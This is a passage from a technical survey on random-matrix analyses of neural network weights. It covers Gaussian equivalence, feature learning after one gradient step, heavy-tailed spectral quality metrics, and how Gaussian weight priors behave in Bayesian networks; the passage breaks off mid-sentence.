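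Apart from the constant, Φ behaves like μ_1WX + μ_2Z, where the columns of X are the inputs and Z is a matrix of independent noise. The spectrum of Φ, which Pennington and Worah studied in 2017, therefore depends on the nonlinear function only through μ_1 and μ_2. If μ_1 = 0, as for |z|, only the noise remains and the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Equivalence also limits what the model can learn. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) note in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that in this limit ridge regression on random features cannot beat the best linear function of the input. If the target is ReLU(β·x), where β is a fixed direction of length 1, the error stays above 0.09, which is the variance of the part of ReLU that a linear function can't fit. Learning the next part, which is quadratic, requires about d² examples.

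Ba and colleagues credit Hu and Lu, among others, with rigorously proving equivalence for random features. They cite simulations in which it also held for features of some pretrained networks. Cranston (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Linearized Neural Networks*, used the equivalence principle to derive a scaling law for regression with the neural tangent kernel.

The argument relies on ρ being small for most pairs, so it requires inputs without strong structure. It also requires the incoming weight vectors of different units to be nearly perpendicular, as independent random vectors are in high dimensions.

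### One gradient step

Ba and colleagues study the effect of taking one gradient step on the first layer before fitting the output weights. They draw the first-layer weights from a Gaussian with variance 1/d and the initial output weights from a Gaussian with variance 1/n, where d is the number of inputs and n the number of units. They divide the network's output by √n, so it starts close to zero. As the number of examples m grows, d and n grow in proportion to it.

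Since the output starts near zero, the error on each example is about y. The step for unit j is then proportional to a_j times the average of y x φ'(w_j·x) over the examples. The slope φ' varies between examples and units, but its average is μ_1, and the variation around this average contributes only a matrix with small singular values. A step of size η therefore gives

new w_j ≈ w_j + ημ_1 a_j b, where b = (y_1x_1 + … + y_mx_m)/m.

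All units move along the same direction b, so the change has rank one. Its strength is θ = ημ_1|b|. The vector b estimates the linear part of the target, and the estimate improves as the number of examples per input grows.

The new weights are again almost exactly Gaussian. Given the data, a_j is Gaussian and independent of w_j, so the new w_j has mean zero and covariance

I/d + (ημ_1)² bbᵀ/n.

The step changes only the variance along b, which grows by a factor of 1 + θ² if n = d. If the output weights were instead ±1/√n, the new weight vectors would form two groups shifted in opposite directions along b. Their distribution would have the same covariance but a different shape.

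#### When the step produces an outlier

The largest singular value of W leaves the Marchenko–Pastur range when θ exceeds (n/d)^(1/4). For n = d the threshold is 1, so the variance along b must more than double for this to happen.

For tanh units (μ_1 = 0.61), a noise-free target ReLU(β·x) and four training examples per input dimension, |b|² = 0.25 + 0.5/4 = 0.375, where the second term is sampling error. The outlier appears once η exceeds about 2.7. At η ≈ 5.4, θ = 2, the outlier singular value is 2.5, and the squared cosine between its singular vector and β is 0.5.

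A gradient step can improve the features even when it is too small to produce an outlier. Ba and colleagues proved that any step size that stays constant as the network grows lowers the test error of ridge regression, if the target and the nonlinear function each have a linear part. The proof assumes a target that depends on the input through one direction, such as ReLU(β·x), and an odd nonlinear function, such as tanh. Step sizes that shrink to zero have no effect in the limit. The gain also vanishes when the network's width is much larger than the number of inputs.

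#### When trained features beat random ones

With a constant step size, each unit's weight vector moves by only about 1/√n of its length, and the vectors stay nearly perpendicular. Ba and colleagues proved that Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such steps, even though the weights are no longer i.i.d. The trained model therefore cannot beat the best linear function. Their predictions matched simulations early in a run of 50 small steps, but equivalence can fail after longer training.

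To go further, the step size has to grow like √n. Each weight vector then moves by an amount comparable to its length, as in the first layer under μP. For an input x, a unit's pre-activation is κξ_1 + ξ_2, where ξ_1 = β·x, ξ_2 is a Gaussian from the initial weights, and κ depends on the unit's output weight. Averaging over many units with similar κ removes ξ_2 and leaves a nonlinear function of β·x.

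This is easy to calculate for the error function erf, because the average of erf(κξ_1 + ξ_2) over ξ_2 is erf(κξ_1/√3). Units with κ = √3 therefore reproduce the target erf(β·x) exactly. Random features have an error of at least 0.04 on this target, but after one large step the error is at most of order d/m, which is small when there are many more examples than input dimensions.

Not every combination of target and nonlinear function works as well. When m/d is large, the proof shows that the error is at most about ten times that of the best such average, so it guarantees an advantage only if that average fits the target closely. Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation usually takes more than one step.

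They also fit the output weights on fresh examples. Otherwise W and the output weights would depend on the same data, which would make the random-matrix calculation much harder. Their setting is therefore closer to pretraining on one data set and fitting the output weights on another than to ordinary training.

### Many layers and many steps

In networks with many layers, even isotropic Gaussian weights can spread the spectrum of the features widely. In *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026) studied linear networks at initialisation with L layers of width n and m inputs. The spectrum of the feature covariance depends on τ = Lm/n. If the inputs are perpendicular and of equal length, all eigenvalues start at 1. With 200 such inputs and width 10,000, five layers give τ = 0.1 and eigenvalues from about 0.5 to 1.8, while 50 layers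 give τ = 1 and eigenvalues from about 0.08 to 4.9. The limiting distribution is the "free log-normal", a matrix counterpart of the log-normal distribution that arises from multiplying many independent random numbers.

Li and colleagues take the limits in depth and width first, then in the number of inputs. They also use the spectrum to predict the error of a toy random-features model. Their result covers only linear units, but it shows that a wide spread of feature eigenvalues can arise without training.

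Following training over many steps is harder. One approach, dynamical mean-field theory, replaces the many interacting weights with a random process for a single weight. It tracks how strongly the process at one time depends on its earlier values and on earlier disturbances. The theory can describe gradient flow in random-features models and in deep linear networks that learn features from random data.

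#### Power-law spectra after training

Hodgkinson and colleagues do not follow the training steps. They assume that training favours features under which the data are probable, and derive a distribution for a trained feature matrix M, for example the matrix of dot products between the hidden representations of the examples. In a simple case its density is proportional to

(det M)^(−α) exp(−β tr(M⁻¹)),

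where α and β are positive constants. Each eigenvalue λ contributes a factor λ^(−α)e^(−β/λ), which follows a power law for large λ.

A second factor, eigenvalue repulsion, can hide that power law. The eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q differ by √((p − r)² + 4q²), so they coincide only if p = r and q = 0. Random entries are much less likely to come close to meeting both conditions than just one, so random eigenvalues tend to stay apart. If q is always zero, the eigenvectors are fixed and the eigenvalues coincide whenever p = r, which makes the repulsion weaker. In a large matrix with unrestricted eigenvectors, repulsion is strong enough to keep the spectrum within sharp edges.

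Hodgkinson and colleagues propose that structure in trained networks restricts the eigenvectors and weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues, which makes a power law visible in the spectrum. For weight matrices, their model predicts a power law that an exponential factor eventually cuts off. The individual weights need not have heavy-tailed distributions.

A competing explanation is that the networks inherit power laws from correlations in the data. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that different architectures trained on the same data would then have similar power laws, which measurements do not support. This argument rules out the data as the only cause, but it does not show that restricted eigenvectors are the other cause.

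Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, fitted the distribution to the last layers of the image network ResNet50 and the language model Pythia-12B. Such fits are weak evidence for the mechanism, because the distribution has several adjustable parameters and other slowly decaying distributions, such as the log-normal, can look almost the same over a finite range.

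### Gaussian weights with a learned covariance

After one gradient step, the weights were Gaussian with a new covariance. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, extend this description to fully trained networks with many layers. In their Gaussian "rainbow" model, the weights of a layer are

W = G C^(1/2),

where G has independent standard Gaussian entries and C is a covariance matrix that training has determined. The rows of W, one per unit, are independent once the earlier layers are fixed. With C equal to the identity, the model is the isotropic Gaussian, apart from scale.

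The layers cannot be independent of each other, because networks trained from different starting points have different hidden units, and the next layer's covariance is expressed in the coordinates of those units. Guth and colleagues found that in wide networks the hidden activations still agree closely up to a rotation, so they rotate the covariance to match. This also lets them average covariances over runs without losing the structure.

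#### Drawing new weights

To test the model, Guth and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with new random ones:

1. Estimate each layer's covariance from its trained weights, as WᵀW divided by the number of units.
2. Draw a new first layer from a Gaussian with the estimated covariance.
3. Pass training images through the new layer, and find the rotation that best aligns its activations with those of the trained network.
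4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly, draw that layer, and continue through the network.
5. Rotate the trained output weights in the same way, or retrain them.

The procedure keeps the input directions to which a layer responds strongly but randomises how individual units combine them. If later layers relied on specific features learned by particular units, accuracy should fall sharply.

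A seven-hidden-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 kept most of its accuracy when its weights were replaced with random ones drawn using the estimated covariances. At the largest width, the trained network reached 92% accuracy, the network with new weights 85%, and the network with new weights and a retrained output layer 89%. Most methods that use fixed convolutional kernels stay below 83%, but one untrained kernel has reached 90%, so the comparison with the trained network is stronger evidence. The gap of three percentage points that remains after retraining measures what the covariances leave out, including errors in estimating them.

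Guth and colleagues also tested the factor G. They trained 50 networks, averaged each layer's covariance over them, and divided it out of the weights. In the sixth layer, this reduced the share of eigenvalues of WᵀW outside the Marchenko–Pastur range from more than 25% to 8%. The remaining share was 4% in the fourth layer and 2% in the second. The test is informative because the covariance is averaged over many networks, whereas dividing a square matrix by its own covariance would make all its singular values equal.

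#### What the covariances look like

The learned covariances had only a few important directions. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, about 30 directions in a layer of width 128 accounted for almost all the accuracy. The leading eigenvalues decayed exponentially with rank, followed by a Marchenko–Pastur tail. The activations instead had a power-law spectrum. Guth and colleagues attribute these networks' departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law to low-rank covariances rather than to power laws. Their evidence comes from image networks, so it does not settle the question for large language models.

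The main directions of the activations entering a layer, which can be computed without labels, predicted the important directions of its weights well, especially in early layers. During training, the weights grew along these directions while the relative positions of the units hardly changed, so dividing out the final covariance nearly recovered the initial weights. In the one-step calculation, each unit's movement depends on its output weight. The covariance changes in both accounts, but the individual units move differently.

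#### Where the model fails

The Gaussian model gets worse as the network gets narrower, and it is inadequate for ImageNet at the widths used in practice. Guth and colleagues cite studies in which units of ImageNet networks had specialised in recognisable objects or parts.

The CIFAR-10 result also depends on the architecture. These "scattering" networks learn only how to combine channels. Their spatial filters are fixed wavelets, which are wave-like patterns with set orientations and scales. Ordinary convolutional networks learn their spatial filters, which become selective for particular orientations and frequencies. A single Gaussian cannot produce this selectivity, whatever its covariance, so Guth and colleagues suggest mixtures of Gaussians.

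### Which results carry over to a changed covariance

If a network's weight vectors are w = C^(1/2)g, where g is isotropic, then w·x = g·(C^(1/2)x), so the network is equivalent to one with isotropic weights and inputs C^(1/2)x. Liao and Mahoney's formula holds for any fixed inputs of bounded size, so it still gives the training and test error, with the kernel computed from the transformed inputs. The covariance C may depend on the training data, as long as g does not.

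The peak at n = m also remains if the new kernel matrix is invertible. A nonlinear function usually keeps this matrix invertible even when C has low rank, whereas with linear units the matrix has no more nonzero eigenvalues than C.

Gaussian equivalence is more fragile, because it needs the pre-activations at different inputs to have small correlations. After a large gradient step, the covariance is roughly I/d + κ²ββᵀ, and the covariance between the pre-activations at x and x' is

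x·x'/d + κ²(β·x)(β·x').

The first term is about 1/√d, but the second doesn't shrink as d grows, so the higher powers of ρ remain in the kernel and the model can learn a nonlinear function of β·x. After a small step, however, κ² is of order 1/n, so the second term is tiny for each pair of inputs and noticeably changes only the linear part of the kernel.

| Result for i.i.d. Gaussian weights | After a small step | When a few directions dominate |
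|---|---|---|
| W follows the Marchenko–Pastur law | Yes, apart from a possible outlier | No |
| K determines the test error | Yes, with the new K | Yes, with the new K |
| Test error peaks at n = m | Yes | Yes, if K is invertible |
| Nonlinear features act like linear ones plus noise | Yes | No |
| No better than the best linear function | Yes | Not always |

The table assumes that training has changed only the covariance. When units specialise individually, as they seem to in the ImageNet networks, we can still write w = C^(1/2)g with uncorrelated components of g, but those components are no longer independent, so the transformed-input argument no longer holds.

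## Predicting model quality from the spectra of trained weights

Engineers usually judge a trained network by its error on new data. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed judging it from its weights alone, which would help when a developer publishes a model but not its training data. They compare the spectrum of the trained weights with that of a random matrix.

### From random to heavy-tailed

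Martin and Mahoney sorted trained weight matrices into six phases, which Hodgkinson and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. Random-like: the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.
2. Bleeding-out: a few singular values lie just beyond the upper edge.
3. Bulk plus spikes: the outliers are clearly separate from the rest.
4. Bulk decay: the edge dissolves into a tail.
5. Heavy-tailed: the tail follows a power law, possibly with a cutoff.
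6. Rank collapse: the matrix loses rank because some singular values fall to zero.

The theory is called heavy-tailed self-regularisation because training seems to constrain the weights even without an explicit penalty. According to the theory, networks in the fifth phase tend to predict best.

The theory measures how heavy the tail is by an exponent α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. It assumes that above some starting point x_0, the density of a squared singular value x is proportional to x^(−α), so the share of tail values above t is (t/x_0)^(−(α−1)). With α = 2, 10% of the tail values exceed ten times x_0, but with α = 4 only 0.1% do.

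Fitting α to k tail values takes one line:

α = 1 + k / [log(x_1/x_0) + … + log(x_k/x_0)].

The starting point x_0 is harder to choose. Martin and Hinrichs try many values and keep the one whose fitted curve lies closest to the data. They report that α is between 2 and 6 in 80–90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks and rarely below 2 in the best networks.

### Tests on pretrained models

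In 2021 Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested these ideas on hundreds of published networks. One of their main measures, α̂, was the average over layers of α log x_max, where x_max is the largest squared singular value of a layer's weight matrix. Within the same family, more accurate models generally had smaller values of α̂.

Wilson and colleagues repeated the test on image classifiers, using both the weights from 2021 and those available in May 2026. The table shows the rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The theory predicts negative correlations, and −1 means the measure ranks the models perfectly.

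| Models | α, older weights | α̂, older weights | α, current weights | α̂, current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| ResNet | −0.70 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| VGG | 0.95 | −0.98 | 0.14 | −0.93 |
| Several families pooled | 0.54 | −0.87 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The pooled figures for the current weights cover a different set of families, which excludes VGG. The exponent α predicted poorly even in 2021, and among the VGG models, the less accurate ones had heavier tails. The measure α̂ did well on the older weights, but so did the sum of the squared weights, whose pooled correlation was −0.88. That sum doesn't depend on the shape of the spectrum, so much of α̂'s original success may have come from the size of the weights.

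On the current weights, α̂ fails to predict accuracy within most model families, and pooling the families gives a relation with the wrong sign. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these models so heavily that the weights are in some sense over-regularised. Whatever the reason, the relation between α̂ and accuracy depends on how developers trained the models.

### A heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed entries

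Martin and Hinrichs use Pareto matrices for comparison. Hodgkinson and colleagues instead use the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model, which specifies the eigenvalues directly. For an N by N matrix, the joint density of the eigenvalues contains the factor

|x_i − x_j|^(κ/N)

for every pair. This factor is the eigenvalue repulsion, and κ sets its strength. A real symmetric matrix with no further structure has κ = N, and a diagonal matrix has κ = 0.

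Matrices with structure between these extremes have intermediate values of κ. Suppose a feature matrix for n training examples and m outputs has size N = mn and is nonzero only in the m by m blocks along its diagonal. Eigenvalues repel only within a block, so a fraction (m − 1)/(mn − 1) of all eigenvalue pairs repel. Multiplying this fraction by N gives κ ≈ m − 1. With 1000 examples and 10 outputs, κ is about 9 rather than 10,000.

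If κ grows without limit as the matrix grows, the model gives the Marchenko–Pastur law. If κ stays finite, the spectrum has no upper edge. For a final weight matrix with fewer columns than rows, the density of large x is then roughly proportional to

x^p e^(−βx), with p = κ(1 + γ)/(2γ) − 1,

where γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows and β sets the scale. Hodgkinson and colleagues matched the model to a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. The first three phases needed κ = ∞, with a separate covariance to produce the spikes, and the more heavy-tailed spectra needed κ of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001.

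Hodgkinson and colleagues prefer this account to three others. Two of these, independent heavy-tailed entries and the Kesten mechanism, predict that the weights themselves follow power laws, but in trained networks they don't. Independent entries also would not explain the lower end of the tangent kernel's spectrum, which in three trained image networks followed a curve that Hodgkinson and colleagues' model predicts. They leave open whether a version of the Kesten mechanism could act on the eigenvalues. They reject the third account, that the power laws are inherited from the data, as a full explanation because exponents differ between architectures.

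Hodgkinson and colleagues consider it premature to link κ precisely to how well a network predicts.

### Does the tail have a single exponent?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, 2022) checked the power-law claim with the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest singular values to the next largest. For a true power law, this average stays about the same over a range of k. In most of the cases they examined, no single exponent described the tail, and significance tests of the power-law fits also gave evidence against a power law.

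Martin and Hinrichs reply that such a failure is likely when the exponent and the start of the tail are not fitted jointly. Joint fitting finds the stretch that looks most like a power law, but some stretch will fit best whatever the true distribution is. In their own example, a layer of the image network VGG19, two starting points fit almost equally well but give different exponents.

The high-temperature model also predicts no fixed exponent. On a log–log plot, the density x^p e^(−βx) gets steadily steeper. With κ = 1, γ = 1/2 and a mean of 1, the local exponent is about 2 at x = 3 and about 5 at x = 6. A fitted α would then depend on where the fit starts. It could still usefully summarize a spectrum, but it would not be a constant like the critical exponents in physics that inspired the theory.

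### The claim that α = 2 is ideal

In their semi-empirical theory of learning (SETOL), Martin and Hinrichs treat a trained layer as a "teacher", average over random "student" matrices with a similar spectrum, and derive an estimate of how much the layer contributes to the network's accuracy. They propose two signs of ideal training: α = 2, and squared singular values in the tail whose product is 1.

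They justify the number 2 by saying that a power law with a smaller α has infinite variance. For a density proportional to x^(−α), however, the variance is infinite when α ≤ 3, and the mean is infinite when α ≤ 2. The number makes more sense as a threshold for the entries of the comparison matrices. In the large-size limit, independent entries with tail exponent μ give α = 1 + μ/2, so α is below 2 exactly when the entries have infinite variance.

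The experimental support comes mainly from a small three-layer network trained on MNIST. When Martin and Hinrichs trained only its first layer, the test error fell linearly as α dropped towards 2. The error kept falling below 2, but more slowly, so it was not lowest at α = 2. When they trained both large layers with a very high learning rate, α in the first layer dropped below 2 and accuracy got worse.

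Martin and Hinrichs examined Falcon and LLaMA language models and found that only LLaMA-65B had layers that reached the ideal point, α = 2. They suggest that the other models are larger than they need to be. It's also possible that good models don't need to reach α = 2.

### A free energy computed from the final layer

Wilson and colleagues instead take a Bayesian approach. They treat everything below the final layer as a fixed set of features φ(x), so the network's output is φ(x)ᵀW, and ask how probable the training data are given those features. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, and a lower value means a better model.

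Computing it normally requires the data. A case with one output and one training example shows why the weights can be enough. Let the final weights w have an isotropic Gaussian prior with variance σ². Without noise, the output y is then Gaussian with variance σ²|φ|². The shortest w that fits the example has |w|² = y²/|φ|². Substituting this into the Gaussian density gives

−log p(y) = |w|²/(2σ²) − ½ log |w|² + ½ log(2πσ²y²).

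The last term is the same for every model trained on the same example with the same prior, so the first two terms, which depend only on w, are enough to rank the models. With m outputs and at least as many features, the same argument leads to

F = (λ/2m) tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ), with λ = 1/(mσ²).

The trace is the sum of the squared singular values, and the determinant is their product. If we choose the λ that makes F smallest, the formula reduces to

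F = ½ log(arithmetic mean / geometric mean) + constant,

where both means are over the squared singular values. Four values of 1 give a ratio of 1, the lowest possible. The values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 have the same arithmetic mean but a geometric mean of 0.25, so the ratio is about 4. The measure therefore penalises an uneven spectrum, and very small singular values count as much as very large ones.

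#### The prior is still Gaussian

The derivation uses an isotropic Gaussian prior on the final layer, but this does not imply that the trained layer will look like a draw from that prior. In the one-example case, w points exactly along φ, even though the prior favors no direction. With many examples, the trained matrix depends on the features and the targets, and its spectrum can be far from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A heavy-tailed final layer is therefore compatible with a Gaussian prior.

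#### How well it predicts

Wilson and colleagues compared F with accuracy for three groups of published models, choosing λ for each model from its own weights. The predicted correlation is again negative.

| Models | Test | Rank correlation with F |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, several families | ImageNet | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia models | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 models | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | −0.77 |

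The result for image classifiers is the strongest, because the correlation for α̂ has the wrong sign on the same models. That result excludes two kinds of network for which F failed. The correlation was 0.00 across networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer, and 0.14 across vision transformers.

Correlations within a family are weaker evidence than they look. F has a correlation of −1.00 for Wide ResNets, but that family contains only two models, so a random ordering would do as well half the time. For the five ResNets, the chance of a perfect ordering at random is 1 in 120.

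The language-model results are weak for the same reason. A random ordering of six models would match accuracy at least this well about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen. Larger models in one series also tend to score higher, so the number of weights might predict accuracy just as well. The derivation also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, but Wilson and colleagues note that large language models often do not.

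### What "optimal heaviness" means

To connect F with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues compute its value for a spectrum that follows the high-temperature model. They define the heaviness as h = κ/β and prove that, for a fixed κ and a smallest eigenvalue near zero, F is lowest at

h = 2γ/λ.

In this model the mean of x is κ/(2γβ) = h/(2γ), so the theorem implies that the mean squared singular value should equal 1/λ. Despite its name, h measures the overall size of the weights when γ is fixed, and two spectra with very different tails can have the same h.

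They tested the prediction on ResNet50 networks trained on small photographs for 200 epochs (passes through the data). After the networks fitted the training set, h fell steadily, and test error was lowest when h reached its predicted optimum. Over training, F correlated with test error at 0.93 in one such network and 0.98 in another.

This agreement mostly follows from how Wilson and colleagues chose λ. They set it from the size of the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. When the model's mean is matched to the data's mean, as in many of their fits, h then equals its optimum at that epoch. When they chose λ afresh at each epoch, the correlation was very poor. They acknowledge that λ has to be tuned afterwards for image networks, so engineers can't yet use F to decide when to stop training.

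For the Pythia models, both ways of choosing λ worked, and the correlations over training were 0.99 and 0.97 for the two models in the main test. These results are better evidence, although any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

#### Closer to random is better

The second half of the theorem concerns the shape of the spectrum. Once h is at its optimum, F keeps falling as κ rises. The next table, calculated from the formulas for the model's moments and log-determinant, shows why for γ = 1/2 and a mean squared singular value of 1.

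| κ | Average of x² | Arithmetic mean / geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.46 |
| ∞ (Marchenko–Pastur) | 1.5 | 1.36 |

At a fixed mean, a larger κ gives a lighter tail, and the Marchenko–Pastur law has the lowest F in the family. Wilson and colleagues point out that networks with random weights generally do not fit complex data, so a network that fits such data generally cannot reach this minimum. Among networks that fit the data, F is lowest for the one whose spectrum is closest to random.

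This appears to reverse the older rule that heavier tails are better. Hodgkinson and colleagues associate a smaller κ with heavier tails because they hold the mean fixed, whereas Wilson and colleagues associate a larger κ with heavier tails because they hold β fixed, so raising κ stretches the whole spectrum. In the Pythia models, κ rose during training while h stayed close to its optimum. At a fixed mean, this rise in κ moves the final layer's spectrum towards the Marchenko–Pastur shape. The older rule averages α over all layers, so it and the newer result could both hold, but the free energy does not explain why a smaller α should be better.

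Wilson and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on photographs with randomly shuffled labels, which leaves nothing useful to learn. F still correlated with the test loss, at 0.82. A spectral measure can therefore track overfitting even when the network has learned no features that help on new data.

### Correlation and cause

Even a reliable correlation would not show that a heavy-tailed spectrum makes a network predict well. In Martin and Mahoney's small network, for example, smaller batches made the spectra heavier-tailed and improved accuracy, but batch size could affect the two separately.

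The data are another possible common cause. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that networks generalise well because of the structure of real images. Nearby pixels tend to be similar except at the edges of objects, and the statistics are much the same at every scale, which gives power laws. Training on such images could produce both good predictions and a heavy-tailed spectrum. Even if other factors also influence the spectrum, it does not follow that the spectrum influences accuracy.

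Martin and Hinrichs cite work in which researchers improved results by using α to set a separate learning rate for each layer, or to decide how much to prune from each layer. This suggests that α carries information about which layers need more training. A more direct test would change a layer's spectrum while keeping the data, architecture and training procedure the same, and then measure the error on new data.

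## What functions a Gaussian weight prior favours

The free energy in the previous section assumes a Gaussian prior on the final layer only. A Gaussian prior on every layer makes the whole network a random function, with some functions far more likely than others. Which functions are most likely depends on the network's depth, width and nonlinear function as well as on the prior.

### Heavier tails in deeper layers

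Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied the values of hidden units when every weight is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero. They proved that, for a unit in hidden layer l, the probability of a value larger than x falls off for large x roughly as

exp(−(x/c)^(2/l)),

where c sets the scale. In the first layer this is a Gaussian tail. In the second it is exp(−x/c), the tail of a Laplace distribution, and in the fourth it is exp(−√(x/c)). The weights stay Gaussian, and only the unit values have heavy tails. These tails are lighter than any power law, so every moment is finite.

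The tails get heavier with depth because a deep unit's value contains products of weights. In a network with one linear unit per layer and the input 1, the unit in layer 3 has the value w_1w_2w_3. This value exceeds 8 whenever all three weights exceed 2, which happens about once in 85,000 draws, whereas a single Gaussian weight exceeds 8 about once in 10¹⁵ draws. The most likely way for a product of l weights to exceed x is for each weight to be about x^(1/l). Each weight then contributes a factor exp(−x^(2/l)/2) to the probability, which gives the exponent 2/l.

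For wider layers, Vladimirova and colleagues tracked how the moments of the units' values grow. For a Gaussian weight w, the kth root of the average of |w|^k grows like √k. Each weight is independent of the value it multiplies, so each layer contributes another factor of √k. Summing over a layer's units does not cancel this growth, because powers of the units' values never have negative covariance.

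The theorem requires a nonlinear function that grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does. Tanh keeps every hidden value between −1 and 1, so the sums in the next layer have tails about as light as a Gaussian's.

This result is compatible with the Gaussian process limit. Vladimirova and colleagues fix the width and let the tail threshold x grow, while the Gaussian limit fixes x and lets the width grow. In a network with one hidden layer of linear units, the output lies more than five standard deviations from zero in about one draw in 460 with a single hidden unit, one in 570,000 with 100 units, and one in 1.72 million with 10,000 units. For an exact Gaussian, the figure is one in 1.74 million. The tail stays heavy at every finite width, but the heavy part starts further out as the width grows.

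### What a single draw looks like

Statisticians often check a prior by drawing samples from it and looking at the results, a method called a prior predictive check. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) did this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* while trying to explain why their networks predicted better with a posterior more concentrated than the one Bayes' rule gives.

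*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reports an experiment that drew all the weights of a ResNet-20 from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, then averaged the network's class probabilities over the CIFAR-10 training images. For a single draw, nearly all the probability fell on the same few of the ten classes, whatever the image. The average over 100 draws was close to uniform, because different draws preferred different classes. The prior favours no class on average, but a typical function drawn from it assigns most images to the same few classes.

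The scale of the weights affects how confident each prediction is. The network converts its ten outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, so the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between the outputs. If the final layer has 64 inputs of size 1 and weights of variance 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of 8. The largest output then exceeds the second largest by 4.3 on average, a probability ratio of more than 70 to 1. If the outputs had a standard deviation of 1, the ratio would be about 1.7 to 1.

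In a ReLU network without biases, the scale of the weights only rescales the outputs and leaves the largest one the largest, so it does not explain why different images get the same class. The architecture matters more, because ReLU layers make the outputs for different inputs increasingly similar. In a wide network with two classes, if the outputs for two inputs have correlation c, the network gives both inputs the same class with probability 1 − arccos(c)/π. For perpendicular inputs in the earlier ReLU example, this probability is 60% after one hidden layer and 84% after ten. These figures only illustrate the effect, because ResNet-20 has skip connections and the example does not.

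Wenzel and colleagues also tried He scaling and got similar results. They then varied the prior variance over several orders of magnitude, and no value fixed the poor predictions.

A network can still learn when typical draws from its prior are unrealistic, because a few labelled images rule out any function that ignores its input. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) uses a sufficient condition for a slightly flattened posterior to learn the true function, which is that the prior gives enough probability to functions close to it. That probability is too small to estimate reliably from a hundred draws. The check is therefore good evidence that the prior misrepresents image data, but weaker evidence that the prior causes poor predictions.

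### Inputs that never vary in training

Labelled data can correct the prior only for weights that affect how well the network fits those data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the other weights keep their prior distribution and can add noise to predictions when test inputs differ from the training inputs.

Consider the linear model

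y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + noise,

where both weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance τ², and x_2 is zero in every training example. The probability of the data does not depend on w_2, so Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged, and the posterior for w_2 equals the prior. Training with weight decay treats w_2 differently. The loss does not depend on w_2, but the penalty does, and it is smallest at w_2 = 0.

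Suppose that x_2 takes the value ε in a test example. This doesn't affect the prediction of the model trained with weight decay, but it changes the prediction of a model drawn from the posterior by w_2ε, a random error with standard deviation τ|ε|. Many such inputs together can cause a large error. With 100 of them, τ = 0.1 and independent noise of standard deviation 3 in each, the error has a standard deviation of 3.

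In a linear model, averaging predictions over the whole posterior removes this error, because w_2 is as often positive as negative. Izmailov and colleagues show that the averaged prediction then equals the one from weight decay, and only the predictive uncertainty grows. With ReLU units, the error also changes the average prediction. For example, a hidden unit whose pre-activation is −1 without the error outputs zero. If random weights add an error with standard deviation 3, its average output rises to 0.76, and later layers receive a signal from a unit that should be off.

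#### Any constant direction has the same effect

MNIST images have black borders, so some pixels are always zero in training. The same problem arises whenever some weighted combination of the inputs is constant across the training data.

Suppose all training inputs are perpendicular to a direction c. Rotating the coordinates so that c becomes an axis doesn't change the isotropic Gaussian prior, so the weights along the new axes are still independent. Because the weight along c is independent of the others and multiplies an input that is always zero in training, its posterior equals its prior. An independent Laplace prior loses its independence under rotation, but it has the same problem when a training input is always zero in the original coordinates. Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace and Student-t priors, and neither solved the problem.

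They tested the explanation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from the posterior. In networks trained on MNIST, the first-layer weights along directions in which the images barely vary followed the prior distribution almost exactly. Weight decay pushed the same weights close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions of least variation reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy but hardly affected the network trained with weight decay. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Comparing the two sets of directions gives stronger evidence for the mechanism than a general loss of accuracy on noisy images would.

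On pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian ResNet-20 reached 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for a network trained with weight decay, even though the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs.

Very small training sets cause a similar problem, because 50 images can vary in at most 50 of the 784 pixel directions. A Bayesian network trained on 50 MNIST images reached 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for a network trained with weight decay. With 1000 images, both reached 90%.

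#### A prior shaped by the data

Izmailov and colleagues' remedy gives the first-layer weights less freedom in directions where the inputs hardly vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights entering each first-layer unit have the prior

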